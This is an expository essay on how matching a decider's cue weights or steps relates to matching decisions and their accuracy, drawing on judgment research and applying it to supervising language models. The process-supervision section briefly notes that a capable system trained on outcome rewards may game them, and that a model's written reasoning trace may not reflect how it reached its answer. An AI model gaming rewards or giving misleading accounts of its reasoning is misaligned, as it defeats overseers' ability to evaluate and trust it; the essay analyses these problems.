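# When Matching a Decision Process Predicts Matching Its Outcomes, and When It Does Not

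## What it means to match a decision process, and what it means to match its outcomes

A decision process is the way someone gets from information to a decision. It covers which facts they consider, in what order, and how much weight they give each one. Its outcomes are the decisions themselves and whether they turn out to be right. A trainee, a written rule or a computer model can copy either the process or the outcomes. Psychologists have studied how the two relate since the 1950s, mostly by fitting statistical models to the judgments of clinicians, students and other people. The relationship now matters for language models too, because a developer can train them on the quality of their reasoning steps or only on whether the final answer is right.

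### Two loan officers who agree

Hall and Novak, two officers at an invented bank, review the same 100 applicants. Hall approves anyone with a clean credit history, and Novak approves anyone who has held the same job for three years. Sixty applicants have both, 35 have neither, 3 have only the clean history and 2 have only the steady job. The officers therefore agree on 95 applicants, even though they base their decisions on different facts. A manager who compared only their decisions would probably conclude that they think alike.

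Credit history and job tenure are cues, pieces of information a judgment can rest on. The criterion is the true state or later event that the judgment is about, here whether the applicant would repay. A policy is the rule that turns cues into decisions, whether the decider can state it or an analyst has to infer it. A cue weight is how much the policy's decision changes with one cue when the other cues stay fixed. If an applicant's history were clean instead of bad and job tenure stayed the same, Hall's answer would change from no to yes and Novak's would stay the same, because Hall puts all the weight on history and Novak puts none on it.

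The two cues always point the same way for the 95 applicants on whom the officers agree, so an analyst could learn which officer uses which cue only from the other five.

### Weights, steps and causes

"The same process" can mean that two deciders have the same cue weights. An analyst collects a decider's judgments J, writes them as a weighted sum of the cues C,

J = b₀ + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + … + bₖCₖ,

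and picks the weights b that predict the judgments best. Nobody has to ask the decider anything. *The Relative Importance of Financial Statement Items for Lending Decisions* (2005) applied this kind of analysis to real loan officers and to students, who ranked thirty loan portfolios on six facts each. Both groups gave credit history the most weight. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, carry the method over to language models. They fit one set of weights to an institution's past decisions and another to a model's decisions on the same cases, then measure how closely the two sets point in the same direction. When the weights differ, they speak of "process misalignment", which can be present even where the decisions mostly agree.

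A comparison of weights covers only the cues that somebody coded, and a weighted sum omits cues that matter only in combination with others. A close match in weights is therefore only a proxy for a match in process. In lending, the uncoded part can be expensive. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analyzes an experiment in which a bank paid loan officers by the volume of loans they originated. The officers shifted weight toward hard information, the kind recorded in the file. Defaults rose by 24%, although the approved loans had the same observable characteristics as before. The officers also made 31% more loans, so the shift in weight may not explain the whole rise, but checking only the observable characteristics of approved loans would not have revealed the problem.

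In a stricter sense, two people use the same process only if they follow the same sequence of steps. Suppose the bank has money for one more loan and must choose between two applicants. It knows three yes-or-no facts about each: clean history, steady job, and savings. One officer gives 4 points for the history, 2 for the job and 1 for the savings, and lends to the applicant with the higher total. A colleague compares histories first and lends to the better applicant if they differ. The colleague looks at jobs only if the histories tie, and at savings only if the jobs tie too. The two officers will always make the same choice, because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together, and 2 is more than 1. An analyst who fits weights to their choices will get the same weights for both. But they follow different steps, because the first officer reads all six facts every time and the colleague often reads only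 two.

In work on language models, a decision process usually means the steps a model takes to reach an answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search in which each intermediate state determines what to do next and when to stop. It distinguishes reasoning from simply recalling a stored answer and from associating words that tend to occur together. Any of the three can lead to the correct option on a multiple-choice test, so the paper argues that accuracy on final answers does little to show how a model reached them.

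Finally, two deciders may share causes, meaning they would respond alike if somebody changed a fact. Hall and Novak do not, as one applicant with a clean history and a brand-new job is enough to show. The officer who adds points and the officer who breaks ties share causes with respect to the three facts, although their steps differ. To test for shared causes, someone has to change a fact or find cases where facts that usually occur together do not. Weights inferred from past decisions are a risky substitute. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, describes a case where a judge's ratings correlate .40 with one cue and zero with another, while the two cues correlate .707 with each other. Regression then gives the cues weights of .80 and −.57. Hoffman points out that the second weight would be the same even if the judge had never seen the second cue.

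His remedy was a "relative weight", which multiplies each regression weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgments and divides by the total variance that the model explains. In the example this gives the correct weights, 1 and 0. The relative weights will still be wrong if the analyst left out the cue that the judge really used, because a correlated cue will then be given its weight.

### Hoffman's paramorphic representation

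Hoffman, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, asked when we can claim to have described a clinician's mental process. He answered that a formula describes the process if it predicts the clinician's judgments well from the same information. But he denied that finding such a formula means we have "discovered" the process, even if its predictions are perfect, because formulas that look quite different can make identical predictions. Suppose a judge's ratings follow √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which equals X + Y when both scores are positive. Although the first formula uses squares, a product and a root to get what a single addition gives, no number of ratings could show which calculation the judge was doing, if either.

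He took the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so chemical analysis gives the same formula for both, but optical tests show that their crystals have different structures. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. A paramorphic representation of judgment is like the chemical formula in that it gets something right and predicts the results of further tests, but does not establish the underlying structure.

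One of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores, and a weighted sum of the scores correlated .948 with the ratings, about as high as the judge's consistency between sessions allowed. For another judge, the correlation was .829. Hoffman then had each judge divide 100 points among the nine scores to show how much each had mattered. The first judge's points differed noticeably from the fitted weights, while the second's were close to them. Two judges are too few to generalize from, but their results suggest that how well a formula fits someone's decisions does not indicate whether that person would recognize the policy it describes.

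A doctoral student interviewed five counseling psychologists at length about how they rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. One of them, Psychologist D, described a rule based on patterns of scores. D looked for high scores on dominance and exhibitionism and a low score on abasement, and counted change and affiliation only as a pair, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model along these lines, with products for the pairs and curves that reduced the influence of middling scores. The model correlated .88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91.

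Hoffman's argument about equivalent formulas counts against inferring that D's thinking was simpler than D believed, because a weighted sum can closely track a patterned rule without being the rule. Hoffman did consider that inference, writing that perhaps one likes to think of oneself as "more complex than he actually is". His products and curves may also have been a poor translation of what D told the interviewer. He called the case a sample of size 1 and declined to argue for reforms from it.

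The same dispute has returned on a much larger scale. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared. Binz and colleagues present it as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that it leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring matching mechanisms from matching outputs the "ascription fallacy". They also found that other language models, given only the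 ability to look up how one of the tasks works, fitted human behavior on that task about as well as Centaur did, which makes it harder to infer Centaur's mechanism from its fit.

Even the outcome match depends on how one measures it. Centaur's headline scores measure how well it predicts a person's next choice when given that person's earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues had it play a gambling task using its own earlier choices as input, it earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less success on the same kind of task. Centaur predicted well but struggled to reproduce the effects the task is designed to measure.

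Changing the facts a model is given provides better evidence than either score. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then blanked out what the participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but left the record of their choices in place. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so the models were not simply extrapolating from past choices. The test shows which facts the models depend on, but not whether people use those facts in the same way, and Oh and Gobet grant that their models "commit to no mechanism".

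### Agreement and correctness

"Same outcome" is ambiguous too. It can mean agreement (how often two deciders reach the same decision) or correctness (how often a decider is right about the criterion).

Return to the invented bank. Suppose that 50 of the 60 applicants with both cues would repay, as would 15 of the 35 with neither, all 3 who have only the clean history, and neither of the 2 who have only the steady job. Hall is then right about 75 applicants and Novak about 70. A trainee who copies Novak perfectly agrees with Novak 100 times and is right 70 times. One who picked up Hall's rule by mistake would agree with Novak only 95 times and be right more often. (A real bank could not even compute these figures, since it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.)

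*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical-journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, describes a program that selected applicants for interview at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. A member of staff analyzed how colleagues made these choices, wrote a program to do the same, and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection. It inferred race from surname and place of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and minority applicants whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of sex or origin. The program successfully copied the panel, and Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias.

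Weller and Barkett run into the same problem with a set of German consumer credit records, which they treat as a bank's past decisions. They infer that the bank gave an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as employment tenure. A language model that closely matched those weights might have learned to judge risk or to discriminate, and no one could tell which from the match.

A copy that sometimes disagrees with the original can also be more accurate than the original. *Man vs Model of Man* reports that, on one diagnostic task, statistical models of clinicians' judgments were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled studies covering 259 judgment tasks and found the same pattern on average. The judges' own judgments correlated .55 with the criterion, while models of those judges correlated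 an estimated .64. Unlike a person, a model applies the judge's weights the same way every time.

### The forward and the reverse question

The forward question is whether matching a decision process implies matching its outcomes. An exact copy of a consistent decider always agrees with it, because the same rule applied to the same facts gives the same decision. Real copies are approximate, so the question becomes how often a near match agrees with the original, and the answer may depend on whether the copy matches the original's weights, steps or causes. Copying a process leads to correct decisions only if the original process was good.

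An outcome match need not imply a process match, as Hall and Novak show. How strongly it suggests one depends heavily on the cases. The five odd applicants were enough to show who used which fact, and the ninety-five ordinary ones added nothing. Varied cases will rule out more policies than a larger number of similar ones. But no number of cases will distinguish the officer who adds points from the one who breaks ties, unless someone also watches which facts they read.

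### What this has to do with supervision

Process-based supervision trains or evaluates a system by rewarding its steps or reasons, while outcome-based supervision rewards only the final answer or result. *The spectrum* (2022), from the research organization Ought, illustrates the difference with an AI adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns and other long-term measures, so it comes to favor whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them carefully. Ought preferred the process-based design because many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, don't produce outcomes soon enough to learn from, and because a capable system that learns from an outcome measure may find ways to game it.

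Both reasons concern what goes wrong when people rely on outcomes. Neither shows that good-looking steps lead to good decisions. The case for a process-based adviser therefore also needs a favorable answer to the forward question, with correctness as the outcome. Without one, the adviser would be easy to inspect but poor at its job. Ought conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single measure.

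The reverse question arises in outcome-based supervision when someone takes a high test score as a sign that the system decides in the right way and will keep doing so. If the largest employer in town closes and half the applicants have clean histories and new jobs, Hall and Novak stop agreeing, and the manager could not have predicted this from their earlier record of 95 agreements.

The easiest thing for a supervisor to reward in a language model is its trace, the intermediate steps the model writes before its answer. A trace describes a process that the model may or may not have used to reach that answer. Psychologist D's interview was also a detailed and plausible account of a process, but a plain weighted sum still predicted the ratings slightly better than the model Hoffman built from the interview.

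## Theory: cue weights, redundant cues and the flat maximum

Suppose a trainee loan officer looks at the right facts but weighs them somewhat differently from the officer who trained them. How far their judgments differ depends on the facts as well as the weights. If both score applicants by a weighted sum, simple algebra gives the exact difference. Psychologists worked out most of this algebra while trying to explain why some people judge better than others, starting from a picture of judgment that Egon Brunswik published in 1952.

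### The lens model equation

Brunswik put the cues in the middle, like a lens, with the criterion on one side and the judgment on the other. The judge can see the criterion only through the cues. An analyst can fit a weighted sum of the cues to the criterion as well as to the judgments, and then compare the two sets of weights. In 1964 several papers turned this into an equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth used to put five decades of studies on a common footing:

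r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion, which measures the judge's accuracy. Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts it, which measures how predictable the criterion is from the cues. Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. C is the correlation between the two sums' errors in predicting the criterion and the judgments, respectively.

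The equation holds however the judge thinks, because least-squares fitting makes each error uncorrelated with every cue, and so with both weighted sums. The covariance between judgment and criterion is therefore the covariance between the two weighted sums plus the covariance between the two errors. If judgment and criterion both have a variance of 1, the weighted sums have standard deviations Rₛ and Rₑ, and the errors have standard deviations √(1 − Rₛ²) and √(1 − Rₑ²). Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the corresponding correlation gives the equation's two terms.

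A match in cue weights affects accuracy only through G. If Rₑ and Rₛ are both .8 and C is zero, a judge with perfectly matched weights (G = 1) reaches an accuracy of .64. If G drops to .9, accuracy drops to .58. Matched weights therefore can't make up for an unpredictable world or an erratic judge, and if the errors are unrelated, accuracy can't exceed Rₑ.

The same equation describes agreement with another person if that person's judgments replace the criterion. If the copy is a formula, it has no error of its own, so the second term vanishes and the formula's correlation with the original judge is G times the judge's R. A formula with exactly the right weights for a judge whose R is .8 will correlate .8 with that judge. The formula's correlation with the true criterion is G·Rₑ, which Karelaia and Hogarth used to estimate the accuracy of such models.

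They describe Rₛ as the consistency with which a judge carries out a rule. That description assumes a little too readily that the rule is linear, because Rₛ also falls when a judge combines cues nonlinearly, however consistently. C can be positive because the judge and the criterion both depend on something the analyst never coded. It averaged .03 in tasks where the experimenter gave judges the cues and .13 in tasks where judges had to find or read the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that judges in the latter tasks were using information missing from the models.

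### What wrong weights cost

Put every cue in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let b be the list of best weights for predicting the criterion, a the list of weights somebody actually uses, and d = b − a the list of weight errors. Using a instead of b adds a weighted sum of the cues, with weights d, to the prediction error. The original error was uncorrelated with all the cues, so the mean squared error rises by exactly the variance of that sum:

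loss = d′Rd = Σdᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

R is the table of correlations among the cues, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between cue i and cue j, and the second sum counts each pair of cues once. The same formula measures both lost accuracy and lost agreement. If b instead contains an experienced officer's weights and a contains a trainee's, d′Rd is the average squared difference between their scores.

The loss in accuracy depends on the squares and products of the errors in the weights, so small errors reduce accuracy very little. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives an example with one cue whose best weight is .9, which explains 81% of the variance in the criterion. Using .8 or 1.0 instead reduces this to 80%. *Approximate Weights* (Tukey, 1948) reports a similar result for weighted averages. The greatest proportional increase in variance is roughly the square of the largest proportional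 error in a weight, so weights that are off by 5% increase the variance by at most about a quarter of one percent.

The cue correlations matter because errors on related cues can cancel. If every pair of cues has the same correlation ρ, the loss becomes

d′Rd = (1 − ρ)Σdᵢ² + ρ(Σdᵢ)².

When the errors sum to zero, meaning that the trainee has moved weight from some cues to others without changing the total, the second term disappears and the loss is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of .8, the loss is a fifth of what the same errors would produce with uncorrelated cues. For example, in a town where people with steady jobs nearly always have clean credit histories, an officer who gives too much weight to job tenure and too little to credit history will still score most applicants about right.

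If all the trainee's weights are too high, the errors add up, and redundancy makes the total error larger because the cues rise and fall together. But if the weights are all too high by the same proportion, the scores are only more spread out and the applicants stay in the same order. This makes no difference to a bank that lends to the top fifty applicants, but it misleads a bank that reads the scores as probabilities of default.

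### Cosine similarity and the matching index

The usual measure of how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction, the comparison that Weller and Barkett made, is cosine similarity: multiply the two lists of weights entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists. It is 1 for proportional weights and 0 for weights at right angles. G has the same form with the cue correlations put in:

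cosine = a′b / √(a′a · b′b)

G = a′Rb / √(a′Ra · b′Rb)

For cues in standard units the two are equal if the cues are uncorrelated. Otherwise they can be far apart, in either direction.

| First decider's weights | Second decider's weights | Cue correlation | Cosine | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (.6, .3, .1) | (.1, .3, .6) | 0 | .46 | .46 |
| (.6, .3, .1) | (.1, .3, .6) | .5 | .46 | .83 |
| (.6, .3, .1) | (.1, .3, .6) | .8 | .46 | .94 |
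| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | .89 | 0 | .89 |
| (1, 1) | (1, .5) | −.9 | .95 | .57 |

In the first three rows, the deciders rank the cues in opposite orders. The weight errors are .5, 0 and −.5, which sum to zero, so the loss is .5 when the cues are unrelated. When the cues correlate .8, the loss is only .1, and two people with opposite priorities produce nearly the same scores.

The fourth row shows Hall and Novak from the invented bank. Each uses only the cue the other ignores, so G equals the correlation between the two cues, which is .89 among the 100 applicants.

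In the last row, the two deciders' weights look almost the same, but their scores differ much more. When two cues correlate −.9, an applicant who is strong on one is nearly always weak on the other, so the sum of the two hardly varies. The first decider scores applicants on that sum and ignores the difference between the cues. The second gives the second cue half weight, which is equivalent to adding three quarters of the sum to a quarter of the difference. Because the difference varies a great deal, it accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the second decider's scores.

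Weight similarity therefore can't be interpreted without the cue correlations. A cosine of .46 can occur with poor or excellent agreement, and a cosine of .95 doesn't guarantee even moderate agreement. Cosine similarity is closer to describing how similarly two deciders would respond if one cue changed and the others stayed the same, while G describes their agreement on cases as they normally arrive. G therefore depends on the population of cases as well as on the two deciders. If the bank in the third row opened a branch where the three cues were unrelated, G would fall from .94 to .46 there, even if neither decider changed anything.

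G compares scores. When a bank uses scores to make yes-or-no decisions, the number of decisions that change also depends on where it sets its cutoff.

### The flat maximum

A plot of accuracy against the weights is often nearly level around its peak. Psychologists call this a flat maximum, and it isn't limited to weighted sums. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) studied experiments that pay people for correct answers and found that people can stray far from the best response while losing very little money. They wrote that decision analysts had already rediscovered the effect "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". They call payoffs a feeble form of instruction, because people lose so little by departing from the best response. Outcome-based supervision also instructs through rewards, so near the best policy, a reward for correct answers will do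 little to separate one set of weights from another. In 1986 Lovie and Lovie introduced the idea to forecasters as the "flat maximum effect".

Samuel Wilks proved a version of this result for test scores in 1938. Under fairly general conditions, if there are enough positively correlated variables, almost any two ways of weighting them produce highly correlated totals. For example, one decider might give half the cues a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of 1, while a second decider does the reverse. The cosine similarity of their weights is .60 however many cues there are. But if every pair of cues correlates at .3, G is .76 with two cues, .91 with ten and .98 with fifty. G rises because the variation the cues share adds up across all of them, and both deciders capture it whichever half they weight more heavily. The variation specific to each cue tends to average out.

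Einhorn and Hogarth asked in 1975 how bad equal weights could get. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, reports their answer for k cues that all correlate ρ with one another. The squared correlation between the equal-weight score and the best score cannot fall below

[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k,

as long as none of the best weights is negative. The worst case is a criterion that depends on a single cue. With ten cues correlating .5, the floor on the correlation itself is .74. With ten unrelated cues it is only .32.

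Even without redundancy, moderate errors in the weights often do little harm. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80 when X and Y are unrelated. Dawes used the flat maximum to explain why formulas with random weights of the right sign had predicted about as well as models fitted to experts' judgments. If random weights do about as well, the fitted models' accuracy can't depend on the experts' particular weights.

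A trainee can use weights very different from the original ones and still reach nearly the same judgments, provided the cues are positively related and the trainee knows whether each one should raise or lower the judgment. A high score is then weak evidence about the trainee's weights.

### Wainer's theorem and its critics

Wainer wanted to show that equal weights are almost as good as the best weights "under very general circumstances". The equal-weights theorem assumes k uncorrelated cues in standard units, a criterion with a variance of 1, and best weights spread evenly between .25 and .75. According to the theorem, the expected loss from replacing every weight with .5 is less than k/96 of the criterion's variance.

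When the cues are uncorrelated, d′Rd is the sum of the squared weight errors. Each error is drawn uniformly between −.25 and .25, so the expected value of d′Rd is k times the average squared error.

That average is 1/48. Wainer integrated the squared error over the range but left out the probability density, which is 2 because the range is half a unit wide, so he printed half the correct figure. James Laughlin published a correction in 1978. McClelland's paper of the same year repeats the old figure, a loss of at most 2.1% for two cues, but the theorem's assumptions give an expected loss of 4.2%. The same error affects Wainer's one-cue example, in which the weight is spread evenly between .8 and 1. The expected loss there is .0033, not .00067.

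A factor of two wouldn't invalidate the theorem, but Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, found a more serious problem. When cues are uncorrelated, the variance they explain is the sum of their squared weights, which can't exceed the criterion's total variance of 1. The theorem's weights average .5, so their squares average more than .25, and four cues would explain more than the total variance. The theorem can therefore apply to three cues at most. With three, the best weights explain about 81% of the variance on average and equal weights explain 75%.

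Wainer added that any interval of the same width would work. Weights between 0 and .5, with the common weight lowered to .25, allow more cues, about twelve on average. But with twelve cues the expected loss is 12/48, a quarter of the variance.

Wainer also wrote that correlated cues reduce the expected loss considerably, but that doesn't follow from the premises. If the best weights vary independently of one another, the products of errors in different weights average to zero, and the expected value of d′Rd is k/48 whatever the cue correlations are. Redundancy reduces the loss from misplacing weight among the cues but increases the loss from getting the overall size of the weights wrong, and on average the two effects balance. Redundancy does reduce the expected loss when the overall size of the weights doesn't matter, as in a ranking.

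Rozeboom's own analysis avoids the scale problem by asking only how well two scores correlate. Let v be the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean, so that v is 0 when the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. Let α be the cues' internal consistency, a standard quantity in test theory that rises with the number of cues and with their average correlation. The squared correlation between the best score and the equal-weight score is then approximately

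1 / [1 + v²(1 − α)].

With twenty cues of similar variance, an average correlation of .2 and v² no greater than .5, this comes to at least .92.

The formula gives only an expected value, though, and Rozeboom explains when it misleads. Suppose ten of the twenty cues measure income and the other ten measure honesty. Cues of the same kind correlate .6, and income cues are uncorrelated with honesty cues. If the criterion depends only on the income cues, weighted equally, v² is 1 and the formula gives a squared correlation of about .90. The true value is .50, because half of the variance in the equal-weight score comes from honesty. A high average correlation doesn't guarantee close agreement if the cues fall into separate groups and the two deciders care about different groups.

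A weaker claim than Wainer's still holds. If the cues are fairly numerous and at least modestly related, and the weights are already roughly right, then rounding the weights to a few whole numbers almost never matters. Rozeboom writes that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". Wainer seems to have moved toward this view too. *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (Laughlin, 1979) notes that Wainer tempered the case for equal weights in a later paper.

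Equal weights also have an advantage that doesn't depend on the theorem. Unlike equal weights, fitted weights reflect some of the noise in the data used to estimate them. According to Dawes, fitted weights tend to predict new cases worse than equal weights when there are fewer than 15 or 20 observations per cue.

### Fungible weights

The flat maximum also means that many different policies are equally good. Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, showed that with three or more cues, any set of weights other than the single best one has infinitely many alternatives that predict exactly as well. Waller calls such weights fungible. UCLA's software help page *How can I generate fungible regression weights* suggests giving up .005 of explained variance, and infinitely many sets of weights come within that amount of the maximum.

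Suppose three cues all correlate .8 with one another and the best weights are equal. One decider uses weights of (2, 0, 1) and another uses (0, 2, 1). Each ignores the cue that the other relies on most, and the cosine similarity of their weights is only .20. Yet each explains 95% as much of the criterion's variance as the best weights do. Infinitely many other weightings, including (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), are exactly as accurate. A supervisor who knew only how accurate each decider was could not tell these weightings apart, even after testing the deciders on more cases of the same kind.

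The supervisor would do better to look at the individual judgments, because an accuracy figure doesn't show which cue each decider used. The two deciders' scores correlate .90, so they disagree on some applicants even though they are equally accurate overall. With enough of those scores, an analyst could work out who was using which cue.

Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the Extrema of Fungible Regression Weights*, developed methods for finding which weights, among all those with a given level of accuracy, have the largest and smallest cosine with the best weights. They used these methods to check how much the weights in a model of executive pay could change at a given level of accuracy. The same check would suit anyone who wants to infer a decider's priorities from a good score. If even the least similar weights resemble the best ones, the score constrains the priorities.

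### Where the maximum is not flat

The reassuring results so far assume that the deciders agree on the direction of each cue. Suppose one officer gives two cues weights of (1, 1) and another gives them (1, −1), perhaps because the second officer believes that long tenure is a sign of low ambition. Their scores will have zero correlation, however strongly the cues are related to each other. Wainer advised leaving out any cue whose direction is unknown. Dawes makes the related point that experts contribute by knowing what to look for and which way it counts, but are bad at combining the information.

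Equal weights also predict poorly when one cue dominates, unless the other cues are close substitutes for it. If a criterion depends on only one of ten uncorrelated cues, the equal-weight score correlates .32 with the criterion, as the floor from Einhorn and Hogarth implies. For choices between two options, Hogarth and Karelaia derived the conditions under which one variable predicts better than several combined. The main factors include how much the cues differ in predictive value and how strongly they correlate. A trainee who spreads attention evenly over a long checklist may do worse than one who has learned only the single item that matters.

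The flat maximum fails most when cues are negatively correlated, and McClelland argues that the process of choosing produces such correlations. An admissions committee needs weights only to compare applicants when one has higher test scores and the other has higher grades. Once it has set aside every applicant whom someone else beats on both measures, higher test scores go with lower grades among those who remain. McClelland estimates that in typical two-attribute problems the correlation between the attributes among these finalists lies between −.7 and −1, even if it was positive in the whole pool. At −.93, with true weights of .75 and .25, an equal-weight score explains only about 12% of the variance in the finalists' true values.

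Correlation may be too harsh a test here, since a committee with one place to fill needs only a good choice. McClelland therefore also calculates how much value the chooser keeps. Suppose the available options lie on a quarter circle, with extremes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a balanced option at (.71, .71). With true weights of .75 and .25, the best option is (.95, .32), worth .79. Choosing with equal weights gives the balanced option, worth .71, which keeps 90% of the value. Reversing the weights to .25 and .75 keeps only 60%. On this curve, the share of value kept equals the cosine similarity between the true weights and the weights used, so cosine is the right measure here, not G.

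Some flatness remains even in this setting. If the true weight on one attribute is .25, any estimate between .1 and .4 keeps at least 95% of the value on the quarter circle. Most of the benefit comes from getting the order of the weights right. McClelland cites an automobile club that scored 24 cars on 11 attributes. Equal weights led to a car worth 59 points by the club's own weights, when the best was worth 68. Weights based only on the order of importance led to the best car.

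*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) argues from Wilks's theorem that changing the weights barely alters the rank order, and therefore the selection. This is more plausible for an employer who hires the top third of a large pool than for one who hires a single person from a shortlist. Across the whole pool, positive correlations between the cues keep the rankings similar under different weights. Drawing up a shortlist based on those cues weakens the correlations among the remaining candidates, so the choice of weights can matter more.

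A dispute over police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s shows that whether equal weights look successful can depend on what they are compared with. Officials wanted a bullet that would reliably stop an attacker while causing as little serious injury as possible, but they couldn't agree on how to weigh the two aims. Researchers advised weighting them equally. Dawes counts the result as a success because the chosen bullet was better than the old one on both counts. McClelland calculates that if stopping an attacker had deserved a weight of .7, equal weights would have kept only 65% of the available value, though nobody in Denver could say what the true weights were. Both can be right, because a rule can beat the status quo and still fall well short of the best option.

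Interactions are harder to spot, because the weights can match perfectly. Let H and S be an applicant's credit history and savings in standard units, independent and normally distributed. One officer scores applicants by H + S + HS and another by H + S − HS. An analyst who fits weighted sums will give both officers weights of (1, 1), so the cosine is 1 and G is 1, but their scores correlate only .33. The weighted sums explain two thirds of the variance in each officer's scores. The remaining third comes from the HS term, which has opposite signs for the two officers, so C is −1 and the lens model equation gives a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

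Dawes's condition for trusting a linear model is that a higher value on each cue should predict a higher value on the criterion, whatever the values of the other cues. Neither officer's rule meets this condition. Extra savings lower the first officer's score for the roughly one applicant in six whose history is more than a standard deviation below average, and they lower the second officer's score for applicants with the best histories.

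## Theory: noisy labels and inconsistent judges

A trainee loan officer can have the right cue weights and still score badly, for reasons that call for different remedies. Some borrowers lose their jobs in ways nobody could have predicted, which limits every officer's accuracy. The trainee may rate the same application higher in the morning than in the afternoon, which limits only the trainee's own accuracy. The bank may also have recorded a default for a borrower who repaid, so a trainee who correctly predicted repayment is marked wrong.

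### An unpredictable world and an uneven judge

The lens model equation separates the first two problems. Suppose the cues predict repayment only moderately well (Rₑ = .5) and C is zero. A trainee who has perfectly matched weights but applies them inconsistently (G = 1, Rₛ = .8) reaches an accuracy of 1 × .5 × .8 = .40. A colleague who has poorer weights but applies them with perfect consistency (G = .8, Rₛ = 1) also reaches .8 × .5 × 1 = .40. A supervisor who sees only the accuracy figures can't tell them apart, and might send the inconsistent trainee on a course that teaches which facts matter, which the trainee already knows. Giving each of them some applications twice would show who is inconsistent. Training can't raise either one's accuracy above .50, because the cues don't predict repayment any better than that.

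In practice the two faults tend to occur together. Across the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, G and Rₛ correlated .42. Neither was closely related to how predictable the task was, so people were about as consistent in noisy environments as in predictable ones.

Random errors in the bank's records lower Rₑ, as does bad luck among borrowers, and an analyst who has only the records can't tell the two apart. The difference matters because bad luck limits how good decisions can be, while errors in the records lower only their measured quality.

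### Random errors in the recorded answers

For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of label noise is easy to work out. Suppose a policy is right in a share a of cases, and each recorded answer is wrong with probability e, regardless of the case and of what the policy decides. The policy matches the record when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. Its measured accuracy is therefore

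a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If a fifth of the records are wrong, a policy that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, and a perfect policy scores 80%. When a fraction e of the records is wrong, differences in true accuracy are multiplied by 1 − 2e. Here that factor is .6, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. The better policy still scores higher on average, but a supervisor who tests each policy on its own sample needs about four and a half times as many cases to see the difference as clearly as with error-free records. At e = .5 every policy scores 50% and the records are useless. Anyone who knows e can recover a policy's true accuracy from its score. For the first policy, it is (.74 − .2)/.6 = .9.

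Given enough cases, random errors in the records do little harm to a policy fitted to them. No cue predicts which records are wrong, so the errors shrink all the fitted weights by the same factor, and the policy still ranks applicants in the same order.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose the wrong fifth of the records all concern creditworthy applicants from the east side of town, because a former manager recorded everyone from there as a bad risk. A policy that judges every applicant correctly scores 80% against these records, while one that rejects everyone from the east side and judges everyone else correctly scores 100%, although only 80% of its decisions are right. The records have the same error rate as before, but the worse policy now scores higher, and a larger sample makes that result more certain.

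Weights fitted to the records are the sum of the weights that predict the truth and the weights that predict the errors. Random errors only shrink the fitted weights, but the manager's errors add a weight on the applicant's address. The more closely a trainee matches the policy behind such records, the more of its bias the trainee reproduces, as the admissions program at St George's reproduced the bias of its panel.

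### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Psychologists use "bootstrapping" to mean replacing a judge with a formula fitted to the judge's own decisions. Statisticians use the word for an unrelated resampling method. The judge's inconsistency acts as random label noise. Because no cue predicts this noise, the fitted formula captures the judge's policy without it.

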